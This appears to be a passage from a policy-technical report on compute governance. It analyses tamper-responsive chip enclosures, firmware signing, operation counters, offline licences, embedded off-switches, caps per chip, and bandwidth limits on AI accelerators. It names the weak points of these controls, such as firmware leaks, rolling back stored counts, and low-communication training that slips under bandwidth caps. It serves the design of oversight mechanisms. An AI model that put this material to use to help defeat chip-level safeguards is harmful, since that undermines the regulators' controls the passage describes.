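Ansari argues that protection should be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material. This is a good argument for a treaty with inspectors, because a government that risks exposure may decide not to cheat. It does not support the hope, expressed in the flexHEG memo, of doing without human inspections, because an owner deterred only by the risk of being caught would be free to cheat if nobody inspected the hardware.

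A tamper-responsive enclosure can work without an inspector because its sensors signal a breach to the chip. A fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and circuits inside measure its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes when the mesh is damaged. Other sensors can watch for unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation. If the enclosure protects confidential data, deleting the keys is enough. Petrie and Aarne explain that if it protects a rule, the device must permanently disable the accelerator before the intruder can remove the controls, because the owner wants the processor and may not care about the data. They discuss applying a destructive voltage, permanently changing links that the chip needs to function, and destroying the circuits with heat from a reactive coating.

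Such an enclosure must be able to detect tampering while the chip is unplugged, including during shipping, so it needs a battery or another power source. One alternative derives a cryptographic key from the enclosure's physical properties. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, even with the power off. But losing the key stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs it for something essential, such as decrypting the firmware. Even then, an attacker needs only one decrypted copy of the firmware, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

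If a chip automatically destroys itself when a sensor detects tampering, false alarms will destroy working chips. At one false alarm per 10,000 chip-years, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about ten chips a year, a tolerable expense. At one per 100 chip-years, it would lose about a thousand, which few developers would accept.

### Level 4 devices and the problem of heat

Tamper-responsive enclosures already protect cryptographic devices, such as those that hold a bank's keys. Level 4 is the strictest level of FIPS 140, the US government standard for such devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although attackers did break an older IBM device. The vendors publish little about how the protection works, so the lack of public breaks may partly reflect how few people have been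 able to study it. Petrie and Aarne believe national intelligence services could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

Much of the research on enclosures that protect chips from tampering concerns chips that draw little power, such as the smart cards and microcontrollers that O'Gara and colleagues mention. AI hardware draws hundreds of watts. The H100 card uses up to 350 watts and has no fan of its own, so the server has to blow air through it. According to NVIDIA, the card halves its clock speed when it overheats and shuts down if it gets hotter still. NVIDIA's newer B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. The most secure enclosure would be a closed box, but that would trap the heat and overheat the chip.

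Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to cool a chip inside a protective enclosure. The protective layer could sit between the chip and its cooler, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through its walls. For air, they suggest a metal foam that leaves no straight path inside and whose shape sensors can monitor by radio. For liquid, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. These ideas still need development, and designers would have to show that an attacker could not get tools in through the openings.

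A larger enclosure around a whole server rack would be easier to build and would not need a new design for each chip. But accelerators fail, and technicians cannot open a sealed rack to replace one. If each of 72 accelerators in a rack had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 77 per cent. The builder could include spare chips, at extra cost. An intruder who got into the rack would also have access to all 72 accelerators at once.

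Petrie and Aarne estimate that protective hardware built into new accelerators would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier development after a manufacturer starts work on it. Enclosures that fit around existing chips could come sooner, but they might be easier for an owner to remove.

### Fixed firmware or an outside key

No enclosure protects against a firmware bug, because the owner can exploit the bug through the chip's ordinary connections. If the chip is sealed, the manufacturer can't fix the bug after sale, so once someone publishes an exploit, every owner of that model can use it at almost no cost. The short working life of AI accelerators reduces this problem a little. O'Gara and colleagues estimate it at around three years and suggest that each new generation could fix the holes found in the last. But owners could keep using the old chips with the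 rule bypassed.

The best defence for a sealed chip is to keep the enforcing code small enough to prove correct. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have applied it to the security code on its chips' internal controllers. Such a proof is much better than ordinary testing, but it is only as good as the specification. It also assumes that the hardware carries out each instruction correctly, and disturbing the signature check breaks that assumption.

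If the manufacturer can update the firmware, it can fix bugs, but whoever holds the signing key can also remove the rule, tighten it or turn the chip off. Splitting signing authority among several bodies reduces this danger. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of a group of regulators. If three bodies each hold a key, any two can approve an update, and each key has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief obtains at least two is about 0.03 per cent. The risk is higher if the bodies answer to the same government or buy their security from the same company, because the thefts would no longer be independent. However many bodies hold keys, the rule still depends on parties outside the chip.

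Updates also protect only the chips whose owners install them. An owner who benefits from a bug will decline the fix, which leaves the version counter unchanged. Forcing the fix would require firmware that expires, stopping the chip unless it receives a newer version in time. Like an offline licence that needs renewal, this would keep the owner's work private but act as a remote off-switch. A sealed chip has no such switch, and its rules hold only until someone finds a serious flaw in its firmware.

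## Counting operations and capping each chip

A chip that runs only approved firmware can accurately count its own work and stop at a limit. Like the toy counting rule, such a cap passes the two-situations test because it depends only on what happens on the chip. The designer still has to choose what to count, store the count where the owner cannot lower it, and decide what happens at the limit.

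### What a chip can count

The simplest thing for a chip to count is clock cycles. A chip's circuits advance in step with a clock signal, about 1.7 billion times a second on an H100, and a counter can add one at each tick. Cycles measure how long the chip has been running, whether it is multiplying matrices or waiting for data. A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic it has done. Multiplying a matrix of *m* rows and *k* columns by one of *k* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*mkn* operations, so multiplying two square matrices with sides of 1,000 takes about two billion. The chip can add that figure to its count when it starts the multiplication. Instructions are a poorer measure of work, because one instruction may trigger a single addition or thousands of multiplications. A chip can also count the bytes it moves to and from its memory or over its links.

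The H100's debugging counters already cover most of these quantities. In a 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance for the think tank RAND, Kulp and colleagues also list counters for instructions, for traffic over NVLink, which connects accelerators to one another, and for traffic over PCIe, which connects them to the rest of the server. Ansari says they suggest adding logic that takes a maximum for these counters from a licence. Ansari rates this as the cheapest way to meter a chip and the weakest against a dishonest owner, because software can reach the counters through the firmware's ordinary interfaces.

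Some researchers have considered memory traffic as a measure. Dividing a system's FLOP/s by its memory operations per second gives its arithmetic intensity, which helps show whether calculation or memory limits its performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends such figures for secondary checks, but considers them too complex and variable to trigger a legal limit.

Memory and power measurements are more useful for catching interference with the FLOP counter. A chip that performs many operations also reads numbers from memory and draws power, so a FLOP counter that stays flat while the other measurements rise is suspicious. Petrie takes this idea from the RAND report and adds that a failed comparison must carry a penalty for the owner, such as losing the rest of the chip's current allowance.

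### Number formats

An H100 running at full speed for a day performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.7 × 10^20 on 8-bit numbers. A cap of 8.5 × 10^19 raw operations would therefore allow a full day of 16-bit work but only half a day of 8-bit work. If the rule weights each operation by its number of bits, a full day of either counts the same.

The rule of Scher and colleagues uses the higher of the raw and 16-bit-equivalent operation counts. Under this rule, 10^20 operations on 8-bit numbers count as 10^20, although their 16-bit-equivalent count is only 5 × 10^19, and 10^20 operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10^20. A chip can apply this rule because it always has the format of the numbers it is multiplying. But the counter has to cover every circuit that can do the arithmetic. California's threshold includes integer operations, so a chip that counted only floating-point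 ones would understate the total.

The choice of number format also affects estimates of national computing power. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that unrestricted exports of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, would shrink America's advantage over China in AI computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The exact figure would depend partly on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit numbers.

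Counting cycles avoids the problem. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, an H100 performs at most about 580,000 16-bit operations per cycle and twice as many 8-bit ones, so a limit on cycles also limits FLOP in any format. But idle cycles count too, so a chip that achieves half its top speed reaches the limit after half the permitted work, the same kind of false refusal that Schneider's stricter policies produce.

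### Memory that cannot go backwards

Like the toy counting rule, a lifetime cap needs a count that survives a loss of power, which rules out the chip's working memory. Flash memory, the kind in a USB stick, keeps its contents, but an owner may be able to restore an earlier copy. Petrie points out that signing the stored record does not prevent this, because the earlier record also has a valid signature.

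The count therefore needs memory that can change in only one direction, such as the fuses that hold the minimum firmware version. Antifuses also work this way. They start out as insulators, and a high voltage makes them conduct permanently. Each increase in the count permanently uses up at least one bit, so *n* bits allow at most *n* increases. Twenty bits can count to a million only in memory that can switch a 1 back to a 0.

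A designer can compensate by making each step large. Suppose a chip has 100 spare fuses and a lifetime cap of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring a training run. Each fuse then represents 10^20 FLOP, or about 28 hours of an H100's work at full speed, and ordinary memory counts the operations within each step. The firmware has to burn the fuse before the step begins. Otherwise, a power cut in the last minute would erase nearly 28 hours of work from the record. With the fuse burned first, the owner instead loses whatever remains of the current step at each restart, so a chip that restarted every day would use up its 100 fuses in 100 days, however little work it did.

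### Powered time and the calendar

A chip with a cycle counter can also measure how long it has been running, by dividing the cycle count by the clock's frequency. It may have several clocks that it can compare to detect tampering, but none of them runs without power. A chip that has spent a year in a crate starts up with the same memory, keys and inputs as one unplugged for a minute, so no firmware can make the two behave differently. A sealed chip can therefore enforce a limit of 4,000 hours of use but not an expiry date of 31 December. A battery-powered clock inside the protected enclosure would keep the date only while the battery lasted and nobody disturbed the clock.

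If an authority signs today's date, a chip that receives the message can be sure only that it is now that day or later. The owner may have held the message back for a year, so the chip cannot rely on it to enforce an expiry date. For that, the chip needs a signed reply to a fresh random number, as in live contact. It then adds the time its own clock has measured since the request, which works until the power goes off.

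This matters for a proposal from US Representative Bill Foster of Illinois. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk he gave soon after introducing a chip-tracking bill in 2025, Foster said he wants chips to check for a valid licence every time they start. Owners would renew the licence about every six months. He suggested that chips could rely on the timer in a Trusted Platform Module, a component he said Nvidia's modules contain. But the clock in a standard Trusted Platform Module advances only while it has power. On its own, it would measure six months of powered-on time, so a smuggled chip could sit in a warehouse without its licence running down.

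### Offline licensing step by step

Petrie's 2024 design for offline licensing does not use dates. He wanted the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips it had already sold. His licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip, a licence number and a regulator's signature. He chose cycles because every accelerator can count them and they track time in use, which is easy to write rules about. He wanted to switch chips on or off, which did not require a finer measure of work.

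The chip goes through these steps:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence. Ideally it holds several, so that work need not stop when one runs out.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It also checks the regulator's signature, using a public key stored in the firmware, which the manufacturer's own signature protects.
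3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computation.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number in secure memory, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter falls as cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Without the chip's identity, one licence could serve thousands of chips, and without the licence number, one chip could use the same licence indefinitely.

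Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second this lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or 6.8 days. An H100 at full speed could perform about 5.8 × 10^20 16-bit operations in that time. Running for five years without a break, it would need 268 such licences.

If the chip records used licences in fuses, each licence takes at least one of the chip's few spare bits, and firmware updates need some of those bits too. The table shows the effect on a chip that runs continuously.

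| Spare one-time bits | How long licences of 10^15 cycles last | Licence length needed to cover five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 204 days | 61 days |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 18 days |
| 300 | 5.6 years | 6 days |

Longer licences save bits but weaken the regulator's control. If the regulator stops issuing 61-day licences in an emergency, some chips will keep running for two months. Restarts use up bits faster, because a chip loses the unused part of its allowance when it powers down. Owners could also save up licences, since a licence for a number of cycles has no expiry date. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. For chips without suitable memory, he proposes that the chip create a request containing random data at each start and wait for a signed answer. The chip would not need to record old licences, but it could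 not start without outside help.

Petrie estimated that a firmware prototype would take about three months and a sturdier version six. He thought this would probably be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into its graphics cards in 2021, which had to recognise a particular kind of work. In April 2026 Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

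The RAND report describes a milder version, in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. It compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. At 1 per cent, 100 unlicensed chips do the work of one licensed chip, so 320,000 unlicensed H100s would need a year to complete a 10^26-FLOP run. An owner whose licence arrived late could still run tests and basic maintenance.

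### Off-switches spread across the chip

In the 2024 design, an attacker who defeats the firmware's licence check controls the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the full design of the small security blocks that Ansari describes, which put the check in thousands of places among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block controls a minor but necessary function, such as sending data packets left if their address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Because a fault in any part spoils the overall computation, an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

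Each block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip collects these numbers and sends them to whoever authorises its use. The authoriser signs each number and returns the signatures as licences. A block checks its licence against a public key built into its wiring and then raises its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

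This design needs no record of old licences, because each licence is tied to one random number. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, received two licences per block per day for five years, the total would be about 3.7 × 10^13 licences, and the chance that a new random number matched any earlier one would be about 10^-25. The blocks also hold no secret that an attacker could extract, since they store only a public key.

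The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and a random number generator can need as few as 70 transistors. Petrie keeps each block, including the counter and the logic it controls, within 40,000 transistors, the size Ansari uses to estimate that the blocks together would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100. The larger problems are that the blocks would complicate the chip's layout, a flaw in them could stop lawful work, and new hardware takes years to reach the market.

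The 2025 design also depends more on people outside the chip. A regulator can prepare the 2024 licences in advance, and the chip only has to receive them. In the 2025 design, the chip has to send numbers out and wait for an answer every time it powers on. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, but at 16 bytes per number, 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. He expects the outgoing data to worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected for security. He suggests licences that last for days, so that someone could carry the data on a storage device if the network failed.

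Petrie sketches alternatives in case one type of block has an unforeseen weakness. One replaces the random number with the block's identity and a counter made of antifuses. Five years of daily licences would advance the counter 1,825 times, so 2,000 antifuses per block would be enough, or 20 million across 10,000 blocks. The regulator could then prepare licences in advance again. But antifuses need a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which an attacker might disable, so the block would have to confirm that the counter had advanced before raising its allowance.

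Another alternative uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authoriser a copy. A valid licence must include 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might have seen half the secret. Forging the next licence would then mean guessing about 25 unknown bits, which could take 34 million attempts, or about a year at one per second. Like a row of fuses, the secret can be used for only a limited number of licences.

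### Lifetime caps and renewable allowances

A lifetime cap is a limit on a chip's total operations that the factory sets and nobody can renew. A sealed chip can enforce it with a one-way counter and no outside help, but a useful cap is hard to choose. A cap above the 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP that an H100 can perform in five years would have no effect in that time. A cap of 10^22 would end the chip's life after 117 days at full speed, and the owner, who paid about $31,000, would lose 94 per cent of the work the chip could have done in five years. The count rises just as quickly when the chip answers customers' questions as when it trains a model.

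A renewable allowance avoids the waste, because a regulator can keep supplying lawful owners and stop supplying others. The regulator can also change the amount when the law changes. But the chip depends on the regulator to control how quickly an owner uses the allowance over the year. A chip storing four weekly licences cannot determine whether its owner was meant to use them over four months.

Foster has favoured the renewable approach since at least 2025. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he planned to have regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting. Reuters described the second as technically harder. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require tracking, but it would require only a study of licensing. The news site Infobae points out that even if Congress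 passed the act, the authorities could locate a diverted chip but not switch it off.

In November 2026 Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the start of December the bill was still a plan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the chip measures that lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, which include the Chip Security Act but no licensing bill. A Reuters list, in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, does not include one either. Foster's party takes control of both chambers in January,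 which should help him get a hearing.

Foster's reasons for wanting licences conflict with the privacy claim in the flexHEG memo. In his talk, he said that owners would have to report what they were doing with large groups of chips, and that licence renewal would let the authorities confront anyone who stopped reporting. Like Petrie, he would split the signing authority, for example so that any four of six countries could together issue a licence, but owners would still have to disclose their work.

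### The number of chips a cap requires

Neither kind of cap limits the size of a training run directly. Suppose a run takes *T* operations on *N* chips, and each chip stops after *C* operations. If chip number *i* contributes *c_i* operations, then

*T* = *c_1* + *c_2* + … + *c_N* ≤ *N* × *C*,

so *N* ≥ *T*/*C*. The run needs at least *T*/*C* chips.

The cap guarantees nothing more. If a developer divides the work equally among *N* chips, where *N* is at least *T*/*C*, each chip performs *T*/*N* operations, which is at most *C*, so no chip exceeds the cap. A chip that has done 10^21 operations as its share of a 10^26-FLOP run has the same count as one that has done 10^21 operations on its owner's small projects.

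| Cap per chip | H100 time at full speed | Chips needed for 10^25 FLOP | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^20 (one of Petrie's example licences) | 6.8 days | 17,000 | 172,000 |
| 10^21 | 12 days | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^22 | 117 days | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^23 | 3.2 years | 100 | 1,000 |

The bound holds only if the law and the chips use the same method to count operations. A licence for 10^15 cycles allows twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so a run of 10^26 raw operations in 8-bit arithmetic would need only 86,000 chips. If a chip failed to count some of its operations, the bound would weaken in the same proportion.

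Under a lifetime cap of 10^22 FLOP per chip, a developer who wanted to complete a 10^26-FLOP run in a year would need 10,000 H100s instead of 3,200, which would raise the hardware bill from about $100 million to about $310 million. The cap would not affect a developer with 100,000 H100s, who would finish the run in twelve days and use a tenth of each chip's cap. To stop that run, the cap would have to be below 10^21 FLOP, which would limit every chip sold under the rule, whoever bought it, to less than twelve days of full-speed work in its lifetime.

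Foster's six-month licence would let an H100 perform at most about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP before renewal. A run of 10^26 FLOP within a single licence period would therefore need at least 6,400 chips, the same number needed to finish the run in six months without any rule.

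## Cluster size as seen through a chip's links

A developer with enough chips can get around a cap on each chip's operations, so a regulator might also want a chip to stop when too many others are working with it. Two of the rules described earlier have thresholds for cluster size, 16 H100-equivalents in the registration rule of Scher and colleagues and about 100,000 in President Biden's revoked reporting rule. To enforce either rule, a chip would have to determine the size of its cluster, and its only evidence of that comes through its links.

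### What a chip can record

An H100 exchanges data with other accelerators over NVLink, at up to 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) counting both directions. Its PCIe connection usually leads to the network card, and through that to other servers. The chip can detect which links are active and count the bytes it sends over each. If the device at the other end holds a factory key, the chip can verify that device's identity from a signed reply.

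A chip cannot determine the size of its cluster from any of this. Suppose a builder links chips in a grid, each to the chips above, below, left and right of it, and joins opposite edges so that every chip has four neighbours. A 4 by 4 grid has 16 chips, and a 125 by 128 grid has 16,000. In both, every chip has four active links and four neighbours with valid keys. Google's fourth-generation TPU clusters use a three-dimensional version of this layout, with six neighbours per chip.

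A chip can't infer much more about cluster size from the volume of its traffic. During training, chips regularly average their gradients (the corrections they have computed for the model's weights), often by passing data around a ring. Each of *N* chips in the ring sends 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradients. If the gradients take up 10 GB, a chip in a ring of 16 sends 18.75 GB and a chip in a ring of 16,000 sends just under 20 GB. The larger ring uses more and smaller messages, but these are not a reliable sign of cluster size because the owner's software sets the message size and can average within small groups first.

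Switches hide even more of the cluster. A switch passes data between any of its ports, but a device plugged into one port has no direct view of the others. In Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, an H100's NVLink connections end at switch chips. In one network layout that AMD describes for its accelerators, all of a server's network cards connect to the same switch. AMD also describes a network with three tiers of switches that can reach about 32,000 accelerators in its recommended configuration. With 64-port switches, a single switch joins 64 devices, two tiers can join 2,048, and three tiers can join 65,536. The cable between a server and its nearest switch is the same in all three cases.

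The owner can also use an ordinary server to collect gradients from thousands of chips, average them and send back the result, so a chip in a run of 16,000 may exchange data with only one address. A chip working alone and saving its results to that server could also exchange data with only that address. A rule that limits cluster size therefore fails the two-situations test.

Linked chips can use signatures to prove that their group has at least 16 members. They cannot enforce a limit of 16 on cluster size, because that requires proof that the cluster has no more than 16 chips, and they cannot rule out others outside their group.

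A chip can still limit its own traffic, because it can count the bytes it sends without outside information. How much this restricts training depends on how much data a training run has to move.

### The traffic of a training run

Developers usually spread a large training run over many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Each group computes gradients from its share of the data, and the groups then average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. A model with 100 billion weights has 100 billion gradients, so at 2 bytes each, every group must send 200 GB and receive 200 GB at each exchange.

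A link of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a typical speed for a network card in an AI cluster, carries 50 GB/s and completes an exchange in 4 seconds. A link of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), an ordinary speed for home broadband, takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The delay recurs throughout the run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16 million tokens between exchanges, according to figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a run on 10^13 tokens involves about 625,000 exchanges. The table shows how long they take over links of different speeds, including two limits discussed later in this section.

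| Link | Speed in each direction | One exchange of 200 GB | 625,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.4 seconds | 3 days |
| NVLink on an H800, a version of the H100 for China | 200 GB/s | 1 second | 7 days |
| Network card | 400 Gbit/s | 4 seconds | 29 days |
| Proposed limit outside a fixed set | 1 GB/s | 3.3 minutes | 4 years |
| Home broadband | 100 Mbit/s | 4.4 hours | 320 years |
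| Proposed limit outside a group of 128 chips | 1 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 32,000 years |

These times assume that a single link carries all of a group's gradients, so they overstate how long the exchange would take a developer. A 200 GB model does not fit on one H100, so each group has at least three chips. If a group has eight chips, each with its own 400 Gbit/s network card, the exchange takes half a second. Some training methods also exchange far less data, which shortens every time in the table.

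A rule can limit this traffic in three ways, which ask different things of the chip, the factory and the owner.

| Rule | What the chip checks | What the factory stores | When a chip fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on link speed | The number and speed of its active links | The maximum speed | The owner installs any chip of the same model |
| Cap on bytes per operation | Bytes sent, divided by operations performed | The maximum ratio | The owner installs any chip of the same model |
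| Fixed set | The identity of each partner, and the bytes sent to everyone else | A private key, the set's membership and a speed limit for outsiders | The set shrinks, or someone signs a new membership |

### The H800 and the cap on link speed

A cap on link speed is the simplest of these rules. The factory can burn fuses that disable some of a chip's links or slow them down, and the chip then needs no counter, clock or message to enforce the cap. The rule passes the two-situations test, and Nvidia has already sold a chip with such a cap.

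In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began to require licences for sales of advanced chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a presumption of denial for most applications. The controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and link speed. The law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the link limit as 600 GB/s, added up over all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory. It applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" that speed, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by capping a chip's speed in a way that new firmware could undo.

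The H100 was well above the threshold, with 900 GB/s of NVLink and 128 GB/s of PCIe. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the H800, which kept the H100's speed on 16-bit arithmetic but had only 400 GB/s of NVLink. Its total with PCIe was 528 GB/s, low enough for Nvidia to sell it without a licence.

BIS dropped the link limit a year later. In its October 2023 announcement, BIS attributed the change to public comments, recent technological changes and its analysis of the first rule's effects on national security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quotes BIS as saying that it wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

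The new rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect that November. It scores a chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence regardless of its links. The H800 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

An export rule acts at the point of sale, so the change had no effect on H800s already in China. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which it reported training on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using some 2.8 million chip-hours. The run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 30 per cent of the roughly 10^25 FLOP the chips could have performed in that time at full speed on 16-bit numbers. The figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* imply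 about 40 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on unrestricted H100s. The two models differ too much for this gap to show how much the slower links reduced efficiency, but the limit on link speed did not prevent training near the state of the art.

The H800's limit worked as its designers intended, and nobody had to defeat it, although the case is sometimes cited as a failure of chip-level limits. The limit was too loose to matter because the H800's NVLink is 2.25 times slower than the H100's, and slower links delay only the part of the work that waits for them. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes making large training runs take about 100 times as long.

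A stricter cap on every link would make a chip nearly useless for running large models as well as for training them. At 16-bit precision, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. The chips that hold its parts have to exchange intermediate results quickly even to answer a customer's question.

### Counting bytes against operations

A cap on bytes per operation limits a chip's communication in proportion to its computation. The chip counts the bytes it sends and the FLOP it performs, and it holds back data whenever the ratio of bytes to FLOP gets too high. Running the chip more slowly doesn't help the owner get around the cap, because both counts slow down together.

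Ordinary training and ordinary use of a language model differ enormously by this measure. Suppose a group of chips trains a model with *W* weights and processes *B* tokens between exchanges. By the rule of thumb from the first section, that takes 6*WB* FLOP, and the group then sends 2*W* bytes of gradients. The ratio is

2*W* ÷ 6*WB* = 1 ÷ 3*B* bytes per FLOP.

During training, the model's size cancels out of the ratio of computation to communication. For Llama 3.1 405B, each group of 128 H100s processed about 131,000 tokens between exchanges, so it sent one byte for every 390,000 FLOP. When the same model reads or writes text for a customer, each token takes about 810 billion FLOP and occupies about 2 bytes. That is one byte for every 380 billion FLOP, or nearly a million times as much computation per byte as in training.

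A regulator could set the cap between them, for example at one byte per 4 billion FLOP. The text service would then use about a hundredth of its allowance, while ordinary training would exceed the cap 10,000 times over. To comply by padding the FLOP count with useless operations, a developer would need 10,000 times as many operations, which is hardly worth doing. The more serious weakness is that the developer chooses *B*. A group that processed 1.3 billion tokens between exchanges would comply, so the cap's effectiveness depends on whether a model can still learn well with so few exchanges.

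The cap should apply only to data leaving the chip. A chip that has just started has performed no operations, so a cap in both directions would stop it from loading a model. Limiting outgoing data is enough to slow training, because every group has to send its gradients. The allowance should also start at zero after each restart, or an owner could get more by restarting the chip.

A single chip cannot distinguish chips in its own group from chips outside it. Suppose a developer divides the layers of Llama 3.1 405B among 16 chips to serve customers. For each token, a chip performs about 50 billion FLOP, then passes 16,384 two-byte numbers to the next chip. That is one byte per 1.5 million FLOP, about 2,600 times the rate the example cap allows. The rule would therefore limit owners to models that fit on one chip, which for an H100 means at most 40 billion weights at 2 bytes each.

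Some scientific simulations also send a lot of data for each operation. Ansari found no published quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training and still allow legitimate high-performance computing. To avoid blocking lawful work on large models, the chip at least needs a way to recognise the devices it may exchange data with freely.

### The fixed set

The 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues proposes a fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. As Ansari describes it, the manufacturer authorises the members in advance. CNAS discusses a similar idea, from a BIS request for comment, that would limit bandwidth outside the group to less than 1 GB/s. The H100's NVLink already gives small groups of chips high bandwidth, but no existing product restricts bandwidth to chips outside the group, and Ansari rates chip-level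 versions of the restriction as speculative.

Before a member of the set sends a partner data at full speed, it has to check the partner's signature and confirm that the partner belongs to the same set. For a set of 128 chips, a member list with a 32-byte fingerprint of each chip's key would take about 33,000 bits of permanent memory, far more than a chip's spare fuses could hold. A 32-bit number identifying the set would fit, and a certificate signed by the manufacturer can link that number to the chip's key.

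The identity check also has to cover the data sent after it, or an owner could let two members recognise each other and then redirect the traffic to another chip. Petrie and Aarne include authenticated and confidential communication among their design goals partly for this reason. In practice, the members would encrypt their traffic with keys shared only within the set.

A fixed set allows at most 128 chips to work together at full speed, however many the owner has. This makes the size of the cluster matter less, though it doesn't reveal that size to the chip. The set relies on peer chips but no outside party after the sale. At full use, 128 chips perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so they would need about 25 years to reach 10^26. A larger run has to combine several sets over the restricted links, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the speed limit on those links.

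*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates such a limit, using Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 H100s, which it calls pods. In training, each pod sends about 810 GB of gradients per exchange. Meta's pods exchanged gradients every 6.2 seconds, so a pod needed 131 GB/s in each direction. When serving text, sixteen H100s can read about 5,000 tokens a second, so a pod can read about 40,000. Each token takes up 17 bits, because the model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so the pod needs only 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s). Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving text.

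A developer under a ban would use training methods that need less traffic, so the calculation assumes exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. That lowers the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. A limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbit/s, would slow even this kind of training by a factor of about 100.

The calculation also covers dividing the model's layers among pods instead of copying the model to each one. The pods then exchange intermediate results rather than gradients. Even if the model represented each token with only 5,000 numbers, a 1 Mbit/s link would carry 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the data by a factor of 100 would raise that to 1,250 tokens a second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run. At that speed, training on 10^13 tokens would take about 250 years.

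The 1 Mbit/s figure is meant as an illustration, and it leaves lawful use little room. The limit is only about 1.5 times what the text service needs, and that need was extrapolated from 16 chips to 128. Images and video could take far more than 85 KB/s, so a pod that produces them would need a higher limit and some other form of supervision.

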